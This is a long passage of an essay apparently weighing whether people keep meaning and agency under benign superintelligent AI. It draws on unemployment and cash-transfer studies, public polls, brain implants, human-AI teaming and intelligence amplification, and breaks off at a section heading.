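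He is surely right that an enjoyable dinner doesn't have to lead to anything, but much of what people do in the present makes sense only because of a future. Planting an oak this afternoon would not mean the same thing to a man who knew that somebody would dig it up tomorrow. The benign scenario leaves most of these futures intact. The oak will still grow, the children will grow up, and the choir will sing in June. The scenario takes away only the futures in which something goes better because of what people did, since a machine could have done it instead.

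The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther argue in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* that a life without paid work loses specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. This more moderate view seems easier to defend than Chapman's suggestion that not much meaning would disappear, since a life can have less meaning than before and still have enough.

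### Cooking for a grieving friend

Ruth's husband has died, and Tom, a friend of the couple for twenty years, comes round to make her a fish pie. The machine in her kitchen would make a better one in half the time. They eat together, she talks about the hospital, and he washes up.

The friendship survives most clearly. Ruth learns that Tom cares enough to spend his evening on her, and she couldn't have learned that from the machine's pie, however good it was. Tom is also needed in one sense, because Ruth wants a friend to look after her and only a friend can satisfy that wish. This is what Bostrom means by sociocultural entanglement. It has none of the awkwardness of Anna's pledge to be sad, because Ruth's grief isn't meant to give Tom something to do.

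Tom isn't playing a game either. Suits's definition requires a player to accept a less efficient method for the sake of the challenge, and Tom would gladly use a sharper knife. Suits's conclusion that only games would be left in utopia depends on his assumption that people there would have no troubles, including grief. A benign AI might cure many diseases without preventing people from dying, moving away or falling out with their family.

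Wolf's account fits Tom well. One of her examples of acting out of love is staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume. A shop could presumably have sold her a better one. The evening probably meets even Metz's stricter condition, since Tom adds something of value that wasn't in the kitchen before. Nozick's experience machine could make Tom feel that he had comforted Ruth when she was actually sitting at home alone, and if he cares about her, he won't want that.

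Bostrom's argument about parents suggests that if amateur parenting slightly harms a child, Tom may be slightly harming Ruth by giving her a worse pie. Here the benefit outweighs the trivial harm. But if Ruth were seriously ill and needed a precise diet, Tom ought to let the machine cook, then sit with her while she ate. The personal value of doing something by hand can outweigh a loss of quality when little depends on the quality, as with bedtime stories, birthday cakes and most fish pies, but not with surgery.

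Tom's attention still matters too, though less securely. He notices that Ruth has hardly eaten and that she doesn't want to hear that time heals. A machine might detect more than he does, and it would be the better choice if she only wanted her needs detected. But she may also want Tom in particular to be thinking about her. He would be doing less of that if an AI told him through an earpiece what to say and when to leave. He might then regret his condolences, as some Claude users regretted the messages it wrote for them.

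His skill is also real, as a chess player's is, whatever machines can do. He made the pastry himself and can be proud of it. But he will keep the skill only if he goes on cooking, and he has less reason to cook on an ordinary day, when he has no grieving friend to cook for.

Being the only help available is one good that doesn't survive. Without the machine, and with no one else nearby, Ruth might have gone without supper if Tom hadn't come. Now she would have eaten anyway. This is hard to regret on her behalf, since she will still have supper on the night Tom has flu, and anyone who wants that kind of importance back has to want her to be worse off. But Tom does lose something, because friends come to trust each other partly by getting each other out of trouble, and they will have fewer chances to do that. His visit may also be a smaller gift than it once would have been, since giving up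 an evening is less of a sacrifice when he has every evening free than when he has to be at work at six.

Chapman would say that the meaning of the visit is in the kitchen, and most of it is. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, similarly says in Revkin's *Facing Momentous Warnings, from AI to Climate, Find Meaning and Value Here* that people create value through their relationships in the here and now. But the visit's meaning also depends on the twenty years before it and on Tom's promise to come again on Thursday.

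None of this answers Buterin or Yudkowsky, because making the pie gives Tom no more say over the future of civilisation. A person could have a life full of such evenings and still belong to a species that no longer decides anything important. If that is bad, it is because of who holds power, not because people's lives would be meaningless.

Friendship also can't replace every kind of useful work. If a machine finds the cure for cancer, a cancer researcher sees her patients recover, as she wanted, but loses the work she had planned for the next twenty years. Her patients don't care who found the drug, so she can't offer it to them as Tom offers the pie. She could continue her research as one of Suits's games, without looking up the answers, but she went into medicine to save lives, and the game wouldn't do that.

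Someone with few friends might lose even more. Take a shy, rather brusque man who can mend any boiler in town. People ring him when the heating fails, make him tea and ask after his mother, and over the years some have come to like him. If their boilers had never broken down, or had mended themselves, most of them would never have met him.

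## How do people fare without necessary work, and what future do they say they want?

In a benign AI scenario, people without work would still live well, but people who lose their jobs today usually lose money too. That makes it hard to tell how much of their unhappiness comes from being poorer and how much from having nothing useful to do. To separate the two, researchers need to study people who get work without extra money, or money without work.

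### Marienthal in 1933 and 2020

The most famous study of unemployment couldn't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing wages. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes what happened in Marienthal, Lower Austria, when the factory it depended on closed in the Great Depression and put most of the residents out of work. People had far more time to read, yet they borrowed fewer books from the library. But they had also lost their wages, and worry about money can stop people from reading too.

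Jahoda later argued that people get five things from a job besides pay: a structure for their time, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, a recognised place in society, and activity. Only the shared purpose resembles being needed by others. A weekly choir rehearsal could provide the other four.

Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service ran the opposite experiment in Marienthal. From October 2020 it offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who had helped to design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted the first 62 people into pairs who were similar in age, education, health and work history, and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months before the other. Some people found ordinary jobs, with or without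 a subsidy, but most worked for a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Nobody refused a job, although participants could have done so without losing their benefits.

In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, its members rated their wellbeing at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 among those still waiting to start. Anxiety and depression hardly differed between the groups. The gains seem to have lasted, since a year later participants were still doing better than unemployed people in similar towns, though only about a third of those unemployed people answered the survey.

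The first group also had about €390 a month more to live on than the second group's average of €888, so this trial doesn't separate the effects of work from those of money either. It does suggest which of Jahoda's benefits people noticed. Their sense of social recognition rose by 0.14 on the same kind of scale, while their sense of shared purpose rose by only 0.06, which could easily be chance with 43 people answering. They felt more respected, but it isn't clear they felt more useful, even though the organisers had tried hard to create meaningful jobs.

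### Work or cash in a refugee camp

One woman in Marienthal said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and that "it's not only for the money". *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes her and tested whether work has value beyond pay. The study involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh doesn't allow them to take formal jobs. On a typical day, a man in the study spent three hours socialising, an hour and a half in prayer and two and a half hours doing nothing.

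The researchers randomly divided the refugees into three groups for eight weeks. One group got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a five-minute survey. A second got 450 taka for answering the same survey. The third also got about 450 taka, but had to work for it, on average three days a week. Four times each working day, they walked around their part of the camp and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total. The researchers told them that aid organisations wanted the information to provide better services.

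Work improved wellbeing much more than cash did. On an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures, the workers scored 0.21 units higher than the first group. Those who got the same money without working scored only 0.06 higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Work also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. At the start, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others. Life satisfaction was the exception, rising significantly with both cash and work.

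The workers knew they liked working. At the end, the researchers offered them an unexpected extra week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Between 66 and 70% would do it for nothing (the paper's figures vary), and most of those turned down 200 taka for a short survey to work unpaid. The researchers also gave half of the participants a certificate to show to employers, and it made no difference to how the workers felt, although they may still have hoped the work would lead to another job.

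Being needed by their families may explain part of the gain. Hussam and colleagues asked people to imagine the most valuable member of their family as a 10 and to rank themselves. Men ranked themselves higher when they worked and lower when they got cash for almost nothing. Women ranked themselves higher in both groups. The families received the same amount either way, so the men seem to have cared about having earned it, as one might expect in a conservative community where men are supposed to provide. The researchers found little sign that a purpose shared with the wider community mattered. People who had been idler beforehand didn't gain more, so the job did more than relieve boredom. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the researchers didn't vary most of these features at random.

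If earning for the family explains the benefit, invented jobs are unlikely to provide it in the benign AI scenario, because a man can't feel that his family depends on his wage if it would live just as well without it. The experiment also doesn't show how people would feel about work they knew was useless, since the workers believed that somebody wanted their data. A fourth group, who knew that their sheets would be thrown away, would have better tested whether people need to feel needed or only need something to do.

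Hussam and her co-authors acknowledge that eight weeks in a refugee camp can't represent most people's working lives. But the work took only about seven and a half hours a week, so people didn't need a full-time job to get whatever they got from it.

### When the money is secure

Lottery winners get money without losing their jobs. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so differences in their well-being should be due to the money. Every $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect is tiny, but it showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and may be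 zero.

The same researchers had found from official records that, over many years, winners spent their prizes slowly and worked only modestly less. Most of the rise in winners' life satisfaction seems to have come from feeling better about their finances. They may also have become more satisfied with their spare time, though the evidence for that is weak.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in two US states that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40 when they were recruited. According to the version of the paper revised in September 2025, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points. People who received it worked one or two hours less a week, and so did their partners.

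Recipients of the guaranteed income spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, which may disappoint people who hope a guaranteed income would greatly increase these activities. Younger recipients may have studied a little more. OpenResearch, which ran the trial, reports in its *Key Findings* that recipients under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to have a job, while those over 30 showed no significant change. But these comparisons by age were exploratory. Recipients felt better than the control group in the first year, but no better in the second and third.

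A secure income doesn't seem to make people miserable, and most of them keep working. But we can learn little from these studies about losing necessary work, because the participants could keep theirs. A Swedish nurse who wins the lottery can give up the shifts she likes least and stay at the hospital, where her patients need her as much as before. In the benign scenario, she could still go to the hospital, but her patients would recover just as well without her.

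In both the lottery and refugee camp studies, however, money raised people's satisfaction with their lives but had no clear effect on their mental health. If that held in a world of AI-produced abundance, people might say their lives were going well without feeling any better from day to day.

### Retirement, stigma and everyone else

Retired people are perhaps the largest group who live without necessary work, and many of them enjoy it. *Changing Identity*, a 2014 paper by the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, compares Germans who retired from a job with Germans who retired from long-term unemployment. On average, those with jobs were about as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before. The unemployed became substantially more satisfied, although many of their days must have looked much the same. The economists' explanation is that retirement freed them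 from a social expectation to work that they had been failing to meet.

This suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from stigma, which might disappear if nobody had a job. But retirement is a poor model of the benign scenario in other ways. Most pensioners can look back with pride on decades of work, unlike a 22-year-old who had never been needed. Many people also choose when to retire, and those who miss being useful can look after grandchildren or run a charity shop. It is unclear whether they would enjoy retirement as much without these choices.

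Nearly all of this evidence comes from societies where most other people still had jobs. Lottery winners who have weekdays free find that their friends are busy working, and people who live on benefits know that their neighbours pay for them. If benign AI made work unnecessary for everyone at once, friends would be free too, and nobody would need to feel ashamed of having no job. But retired people would no longer be needed to collect their grandchildren from school while the parents work, which is one of the ways they stay useful now.

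Marienthal and the refugee camp are the nearest thing to a test of shared unemployment, because hardly anyone in either place had a job. Having others in the same position is evidently not enough to remove the distress, since Marienthal's residents became apathetic together and the refugees kept asking for something to do with their hands. But both groups were also poor and had grown up expecting to work, and the refugees had been driven from their homes. People might fare quite differently in a rich society where children grew up never expecting to need a job. No experiment can create such a society, and one or two generations of adults who had expected to work would have to live through the change first.

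### What people expect and what they want

Most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults to think about "the U.S. over the next 20 years" and say whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference. Seventy-one percent said fewer, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% said more. In the same survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. These answers don't show how people feel about having less work, because someone who expects fewer jobs could either welcome or dread losing their own.

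Other polls have asked about more than employment. In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked a sample of US adults, weighted to match the population, "By 2035, how will humans' interactions with LLMs change the essence of being human?" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) A quarter expected changes mostly for the worse, 9% mostly for the better, and 41% a fairly equal mixture. On people's sense of individual agency, 49% expected AI to have a more negative effect and 11% a more positive one. On "self-identity, meaning and purpose in life", the figures were 42% and 9%.

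The center had asked technology experts similar questions for its report *Being Human in 2035*. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reports that a majority expected "deep and meaningful" or even "dramatic" change within a decade. The experts were pessimistic about nine of twelve human capacities, including agency and the sense of purpose, but more of them expected improvement than decline in curiosity and learning, in decision-making, and in creativity. The public was pessimistic about all twelve.

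The expert results come from what the Imagining the Digital Future Center calls a "nonscientific canvassing" of a non-random sample, so they don't show what experts in general think. The Center chose whom to invite, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The essays that some of them wrote are probably more useful than the percentages. In the Center's *Essays Part III*, Andy Opel, a professor of communications at Florida State University, argues that separating people's identities from their jobs could leave more room for care, creativity and relationships. He adds that this could only happen if everyone's basic needs were met, and he doubts that the owners of AI will share the benefits widely. In the same collection, Jonathan Grudin thinks AI can make skilled workers more productive while taking away the parts of the job they enjoy. A question about "being human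 in 2035" covers both the life after work that Opel imagines and Grudin's picture of work that continues but gets worse.

Questions about superintelligence have a similar problem, because most people think of danger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that Americans want superhuman AI regulated or prohibited. Its survey also found that about half of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, and that two-thirds thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. People who fear a catastrophe have a reason to want a ban, but it is unclear whether they would still want one if they were sure AI would be benign.

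Americans have a clearer preference about control. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that people still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. They may distrust AI's judgement, in which case the preference could weaken as AI improves. Or they may think that some decisions belong to people however well a machine would make them, which is closer to the objection Pettit would raise.

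These answers don't show how many people are lions and how many are sheep, in Buterin's terms. To find out, a poll would have to ask people to assume that AI was safe and everyone had plenty of money, and then to choose between that life and a poorer one in which other people relied on their work. Even then, the answers could be wrong, because people are not very good at predicting how they would feel in a life they have never tried. The refugees' decision to give up 200 taka to work is better evidence of what they wanted, because they had already done the job for eight weeks and the money was real.

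Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) comes closest to asking what people would do instead. It surveyed 2,702 registered US voters in April 2026, and nearly 1,000 of them answered an open-ended question about what people should do if AI keeps doing more of the work. The question covered both how people should earn a living and how they could "feel like they have a purpose", so it combined income and purpose, which Hussam and her co-authors took care to separate.

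Some voters answered that care and human connection can't be replaced, which is much like Ruth's reason for wanting Tom in her kitchen. Others recommended skilled trades, but these would only help until robots could do jobs like mending boilers. A third group questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all. An income without work would cover the repairman's rent, but he would still have to find another way to meet people.

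## Would enhancing human minds let people take part?

The voters who suggested care work, skilled trades or an income without a job were looking for ways to live with AI that outperforms people. Supporters of augmentation want to close the gap instead, by making people more intelligent. In his conversation with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Vitalik Buterin made the case roughly like this:

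1. People improve slowly and AI improves quickly, so AI will end up far more intelligent than any person.
2. Superintelligence is so powerful that it will run the world.
3. If the superintelligence is AI, people will have no say in the future.
4. People who want to keep their agency should therefore become superintelligent themselves.

Buterin thinks people should explore about ten methods at once. Noel Sharkey, who regards AI as a tool, would reject the second step. After all, the most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. Buterin answers that in a competitive world, those who hand their decisions to AI will beat those who don't. Even if he is right, the last step is useful advice only if some method of making people superintelligent works in time.

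Elon Musk thinks people would struggle to keep up with AI mainly because the link between brain and computer is slow. People take in words through their eyes and ears and reply with their fingers or voices, while computers exchange data millions of times faster. On this view, an implant that sped up the link would let people keep up. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world unless they merge with machines. It adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman calls this "the merge" and considered it inevitable, at least in 2017.

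### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants by the end of January 2026, two years after Noland Arbaugh received the first implant. Its trials are open in four countries, but no health authority has approved the device, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which compiles the company's announcements. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes the implant as 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which sit in the part of the brain that controls movement. When a participant tries to move a hand, software turns the brain's signals into cursor movements. One participant has fed himself with a robotic arm, and a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

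Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, which depends on how quickly and accurately someone picks targets on a screen. Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so one correct choice every second on a grid of that size is 10 bits per second. The company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that this figure comes from the company and that laboratories use different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare.

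Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second. The best implants have therefore caught up with a mouse, a great achievement for people who cannot move their hands. Nine years earlier, the fastest of three volunteers in a Stanford study managed 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The same article quotes Musk's prediction that implants would eventually beat the record "by orders of magnitude". That hasn't started to happen. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* records that Arbaugh reached 9.51 in July 2024 with only 15% of his electrodes working. The best result has risen by less than a fifth since.

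Convenience has improved more. Some participants who used to spend ten minutes a day recalibrating their implants now spend ten minutes a week. Speech through implants is also getting faster. In the first week of using a speech implant, one participant produced 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8%, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). Ordinary conversation is about twice as fast.

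### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, may explain why the mouse and the implant end up at nearly the same speed. It compared how much information people handle in typing, movement, perception and memory, and usually found about 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that Zheng and Meister counted only information that changes the result of a task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard she presses the key does not.

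An expert typist types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit of new information, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The estimate for typing is therefore about 10 bits a second.

If thinking runs at about this rate, a link that could carry a million bits a second would be idle nearly all the time while the person decided what to say. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an implant with a vast number of electrodes might be about as fast as talking on the phone.

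Companies that make implants have reasons to dislike this conclusion. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, samples a person's movements ten times a second and estimates that they carry about 465 bits a second. It also points out that a pianist reads the music, listens to the sound and works the pedals at once. But a measure based on movement includes details that may make no difference to the result, such as the exact path of a finger towards a key. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's own device transmits more than 200 bits a second, but this figure measures the capacity of the hardware rather than how fast a person can decide.

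Jiang raises a better objection, that Zheng and Meister measured people using ordinary bodies. Thoughts might run faster than anyone can express them, as anyone who has grasped something in an instant and then needed five minutes to explain it will suspect. Nobody knows how much faster. An implant would also have to distinguish the words a person wants to send from those she is only thinking, since the same word may be active in her brain when she means to say it, reads it silently or decides against it. She would have to confirm which words to send, which takes time. The software could save that time by guessing, but the more it guessed, the less the message would come from her.

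A faster link wouldn't obviously help people take in information, either. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that screens already get information from the internet into the brain, and the eyes handle that step well. The slow part is connecting new information to what a person already knows and believes, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores any of that. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload physical skills at all, because one pianist's brain activity wouldn't fit another pianist's hands.

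Suppose Paradromics is right and people could reach 465 bits a second. The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote nearly 100 billion words in 88 hours. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is about 1.5 million bits a second, more than 3,000 times as fast. A lot of it was surely repetition and dead ends, but a person communicating at 465 bits a second still couldn't have kept up.

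On the other hand, people don't need a fast link to a computer to have a say. Communicating a decision about whether to keep a farm takes one bit, and a prime minister can change millions of lives by saying yes or no. If people become bystanders, it will be because they don't know which answer to give, and a faster link won't give them that knowledge.

One of Neuralink's latest prototypes shows how far brain implants are from merging people with AI. A man who can no longer move or speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a request. Grok, an AI made by another of Musk's companies, takes control of his computer and does what he asked. This gives him back some of the agency his illness took away. But anyone with a keyboard can already give an AI a short instruction and let it do the rest.

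### The bird and the aeroplane

Wiblin had two objections to Buterin's plan. One was that it would come too late, because powerful AI might arrive within five or ten years and useful implants would take longer. The other was that combining people with AI might make the AI worse. He compared it to building a flying machine around a bird. A pure machine would fly from New York to London faster, because the bird would add weight and contribute nothing. He expects a human brain to hold back an advanced AI in the same way, because it is an old component that nobody designed for the purpose. The pressures that make people adopt AI would then also make them drop the human part, unless somebody managed to ban AI that lacked one.

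Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, so engineers can work on it as a mathematical problem without knowing anything about society. He thinks intelligence is different because success in the world depends heavily on politics, and he cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved largely so that people could deceive one another and see through deception. He also pointed out that AI companies already build on human intelligence, since they train their systems on enormous amounts of text and video that people made.

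This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human minds contain nothing useful to AI, but it doesn't do as much to secure a role for people. Once an AI has learned what it can from human writing, it doesn't need to keep the writers involved. If Buterin is right about politics, living people might have a more lasting role, because they keep changing and an AI has to get along with them. But the persuasive ability of current systems suggests that people can't count on keeping an advantage in social skill. Buterin himself conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part.

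The analogy assumes that the purpose is to reach London as fast as possible. If the purpose is for the bird to get there, an empty aeroplane is useless however fast it flies. People who want to take part in running the future might accept a slower and less capable system in order to be part of it. That could preserve their agency, but they still wouldn't be needed, because they would be included by everyone's agreement and not because they made the system work better.

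### What people add to a machine

Chess provides some evidence of what happens when people work with superior machines. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at working with their computers, and for some years such partnerships were a popular example of how people would stay useful.

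The advantage didn't last, because chess programs improved until they rarely needed correcting. Players in international correspondence chess are still allowed to consult programs and have days to think about each move, yet nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A player with a good program evidently struggles to find anything the opponent's program has missed.

By 2024, research on other tasks had found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI usually improved results when people were better at the task, but adding people usually made results worse when the AI was better, often because they couldn't tell when to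 trust it. Combinations did relatively well at creating things such as text and images, though few of the experiments covered that.

Those experiments involved much weaker AI than exists now, and they rarely gave people long to learn how to work with it. But better AI doesn't automatically produce better teams. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people to work out what was wrong in invented medical cases. The language models, which dated from 2024, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Communication failed because people left out important symptoms and overlooked correct suggestions, not because it was slow. A newer model might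 ask better questions, but the team would then improve because the machine had improved.

People still add something where AI is weak. For example, the researchers who rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026 knew something the agents didn't. But a superintelligence would by definition have few weak areas, so making people cleverer would make them needed only if they became better than the AI at something that mattered.

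### Changing the brain itself

If thinking is the bottleneck, improving thinking makes more sense than improving the link. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveys possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce" because nobody knows how to write software that would do something useful for the brain's own thinking. He has more hope for connecting parts of the brain to each other, or one person's brain to another's. The table draws on his account, which involves guesswork, and he describes the figures in his own summary table as made up.

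| Method | Possible gain | What stands in the way | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic connections between brain areas | Unknown | Probably needs over a million connections, and implants have fewer than 10,000 | Electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
| Gene editing in adult brains | At best 30 to 45 IQ points | Many cells don't receive the edits, and some genes have already done their work | Damage to DNA |
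| Genetic changes before birth | About 50 IQ points, perhaps more | Nobody can yet reliably make the altered cell develop normally, and the child has to grow up | The child cannot consent |
| Copying a brain into a computer | No limit set by the size of a skull | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons | Distorted values, and a shortcut to more powerful AI |

Benson-Tilsen is confident that genetic changes before birth will work. His estimate rests on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The IQ score he uses explains a little over 12% of the differences between people. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that, about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. If scientists could produce a cell whose score was 10 standard deviations above average, the expected gain in IQ would be

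10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points,

since a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points.

Nobody has lived with a genetic score near 10 standard deviations above average. Variants that each help a little in ordinary combinations may not keep adding up when a person has nearly all of them. The scores also partly reflect the families in which people grow up, which a laboratory can't reproduce in a cell. Both problems suggest that 50 points is optimistic, although half that would still be a large gain.

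Choosing among embryos, which some companies already offer, does much less. The best of ten embryos from the same parents would score about 1.1 standard deviations above the embryos' average. Benson-Tilsen's formula puts that gain at 5 or 6 IQ points, and the true figure is probably lower. Parents wouldn't notice a difference that small in their child, and it would be negligible compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

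Timing is a worse problem than the size of the enhancement. In July 2026, Musk forecast that AI would surpass the sum of human intelligence in about five years. If he is right, a child conceived today would only be starting school by then. Adults could use implants or gene editing sooner, but nobody has yet used either to make a healthy person substantially more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmenting human minds to equipping a horse with 1908 technology to beat the Model T, the first mass-market car. They argue that engineers would build a racing car long before they built a mechanical horse that could keep up with it, even if such a horse might eventually be possible. They also suspect that augmentation research could help AI, because AI researchers might use early discoveries about how the brain represents ideas before the biologists had finished their work. Benson-Tilsen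 has the same worry about copying brains, because even an incomplete copy could be a big step towards more powerful AI.

Even so, all three want people to pursue augmentation. They think AI will probably destroy humanity unless cleverer people find a way to prevent it, a reason that doesn't apply if AI is benign. Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average because he thinks that would be enough to work out how to build AI safely. He doesn't suggest that they could match a superintelligence afterwards.

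Enhanced people might still understand more of what an advanced AI was doing. Conitzer thought people could still contribute usefully to decisions alongside a modest superintelligence, and enhanced people could presumably do so alongside a somewhat more capable one. They might learn from an AI's mathematics and explain it to others, as the four grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess, though they would remain some way behind the AI. That may not satisfy anyone who wants to be Buterin's lion, but it would be very useful to everyone who has to decide whether to trust the AI.

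Copying minds into computers is the only method on the list that might let people keep pace. A copied mind could run faster on faster hardware, and others could inspect and improve it. It could also be duplicated, which worries Buterin. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of copied minds in which those willing to multiply take over, until every copy has to work constantly to pay for its own computing. Buterin fears that competition might favour minds that were less and less conscious. He said he might well leave such a world on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

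### Who would be taking part?

If augmentation worked perfectly for only one person in a hundred, everyone else would be no more able to follow or direct events than before, and they would depend on some of their neighbours as well as on AI. That might be better than depending on AI alone, since the neighbours would remember being ordinary. But the benign scenario assumes only that AI won't oppress or neglect anyone. Enhanced people might still do so, because they would have careers, rivals and children to favour.

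Price might be the easier problem to solve. Governments could pay for implants as they pay for vaccinations, and the cost would probably fall. People who don't want an implant are harder to help. A woman might refuse because she is afraid of brain surgery, because her religion forbids it, or because she likes her mind as it is. If everyone on the town council had an implant and debated at a speed she couldn't follow, she would still have the right to stand for election, but she couldn't take part in the debates if she won. Polygenic scores would create a different inequality, since most of them come from studies of people with European ancestry and predict less well for everyone else.

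Augmentation could also give somebody new power over those who accepted it. John Danaher raised this objection to his own cyborg utopia, and the Grok prototype already gives it some force, because Musk controls the companies that made the implant and the AI. Philip Pettit would ask what stopped the supplier from changing the software. An augmented person might be very clever, but she would not be very free if she could take part in the affairs of a superintelligence only while her subscription lasted.

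Enhancement also may not help the people who feared being left out. Genetic changes before birth can't help anyone now alive. They produce new people, who may be delighted to take part, while their parents are still left out. A copied brain might have all of a man's memories and plans, but if the scan left him unharmed, he would be no better able to understand AI than before, and his copy would be the one taking part.

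The philosopher Derek Parfit would have thought it a mistake to worry about which of them was really him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is that a person's memories, intentions and character continue, whether or not the result counts as the same person. That makes copying more acceptable but drastic improvement less so, because the more a mind changes, the less of the original continues. An implant that did a million times as much thinking as the brain would raise the same doubt as Conitzer's ants that understood physics. The whole system might take part in everything, while the original person contributed about as much as the widget-maker did to the Mind.

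Growing up is a more encouraging comparison. A woman of forty understands far more than she did at six and wants different things, yet we don't think the child was excluded from adult life and replaced by a stranger. She changed gradually and increasingly chose the direction herself. People could perhaps grow into much greater minds in the same way, as Yudkowsky proposed for the citizens of the Culture. But her growth took thirty-four years, and an augmented person could catch up with AI only if it didn't get too far ahead in the meantime.

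## Could people keep authority over goals while AI does the rest?

People might still decide what AI should do even if they never match its abilities. Suppose the sea threatens a town. An AI could forecast the tides, price every possible response and carry out whichever one the residents chose. Some residents would give up the beach for a sea wall that saved the harbour, and others would rather move the town inland. The AI may know far more about the sea than they do, but no forecast can show which option they ought to prefer.

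The case for keeping human authority over goals is that deciding what is worth doing doesn't depend on who is most intelligent, so people could go on doing it however clever AI became, while AI found the means. But goals and means aren't fully separate, because means have side effects that people also care about. If the residents asked only for a dry town and left the rest to AI, AI would decide what happened to the beach. To choose goals in any serious sense, they would have to know the main consequences of each plan and be able to reject it. That would be hard if, as Conitzer fears, AI had options that nobody could conceive of.

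### Supplying wants and giving orders

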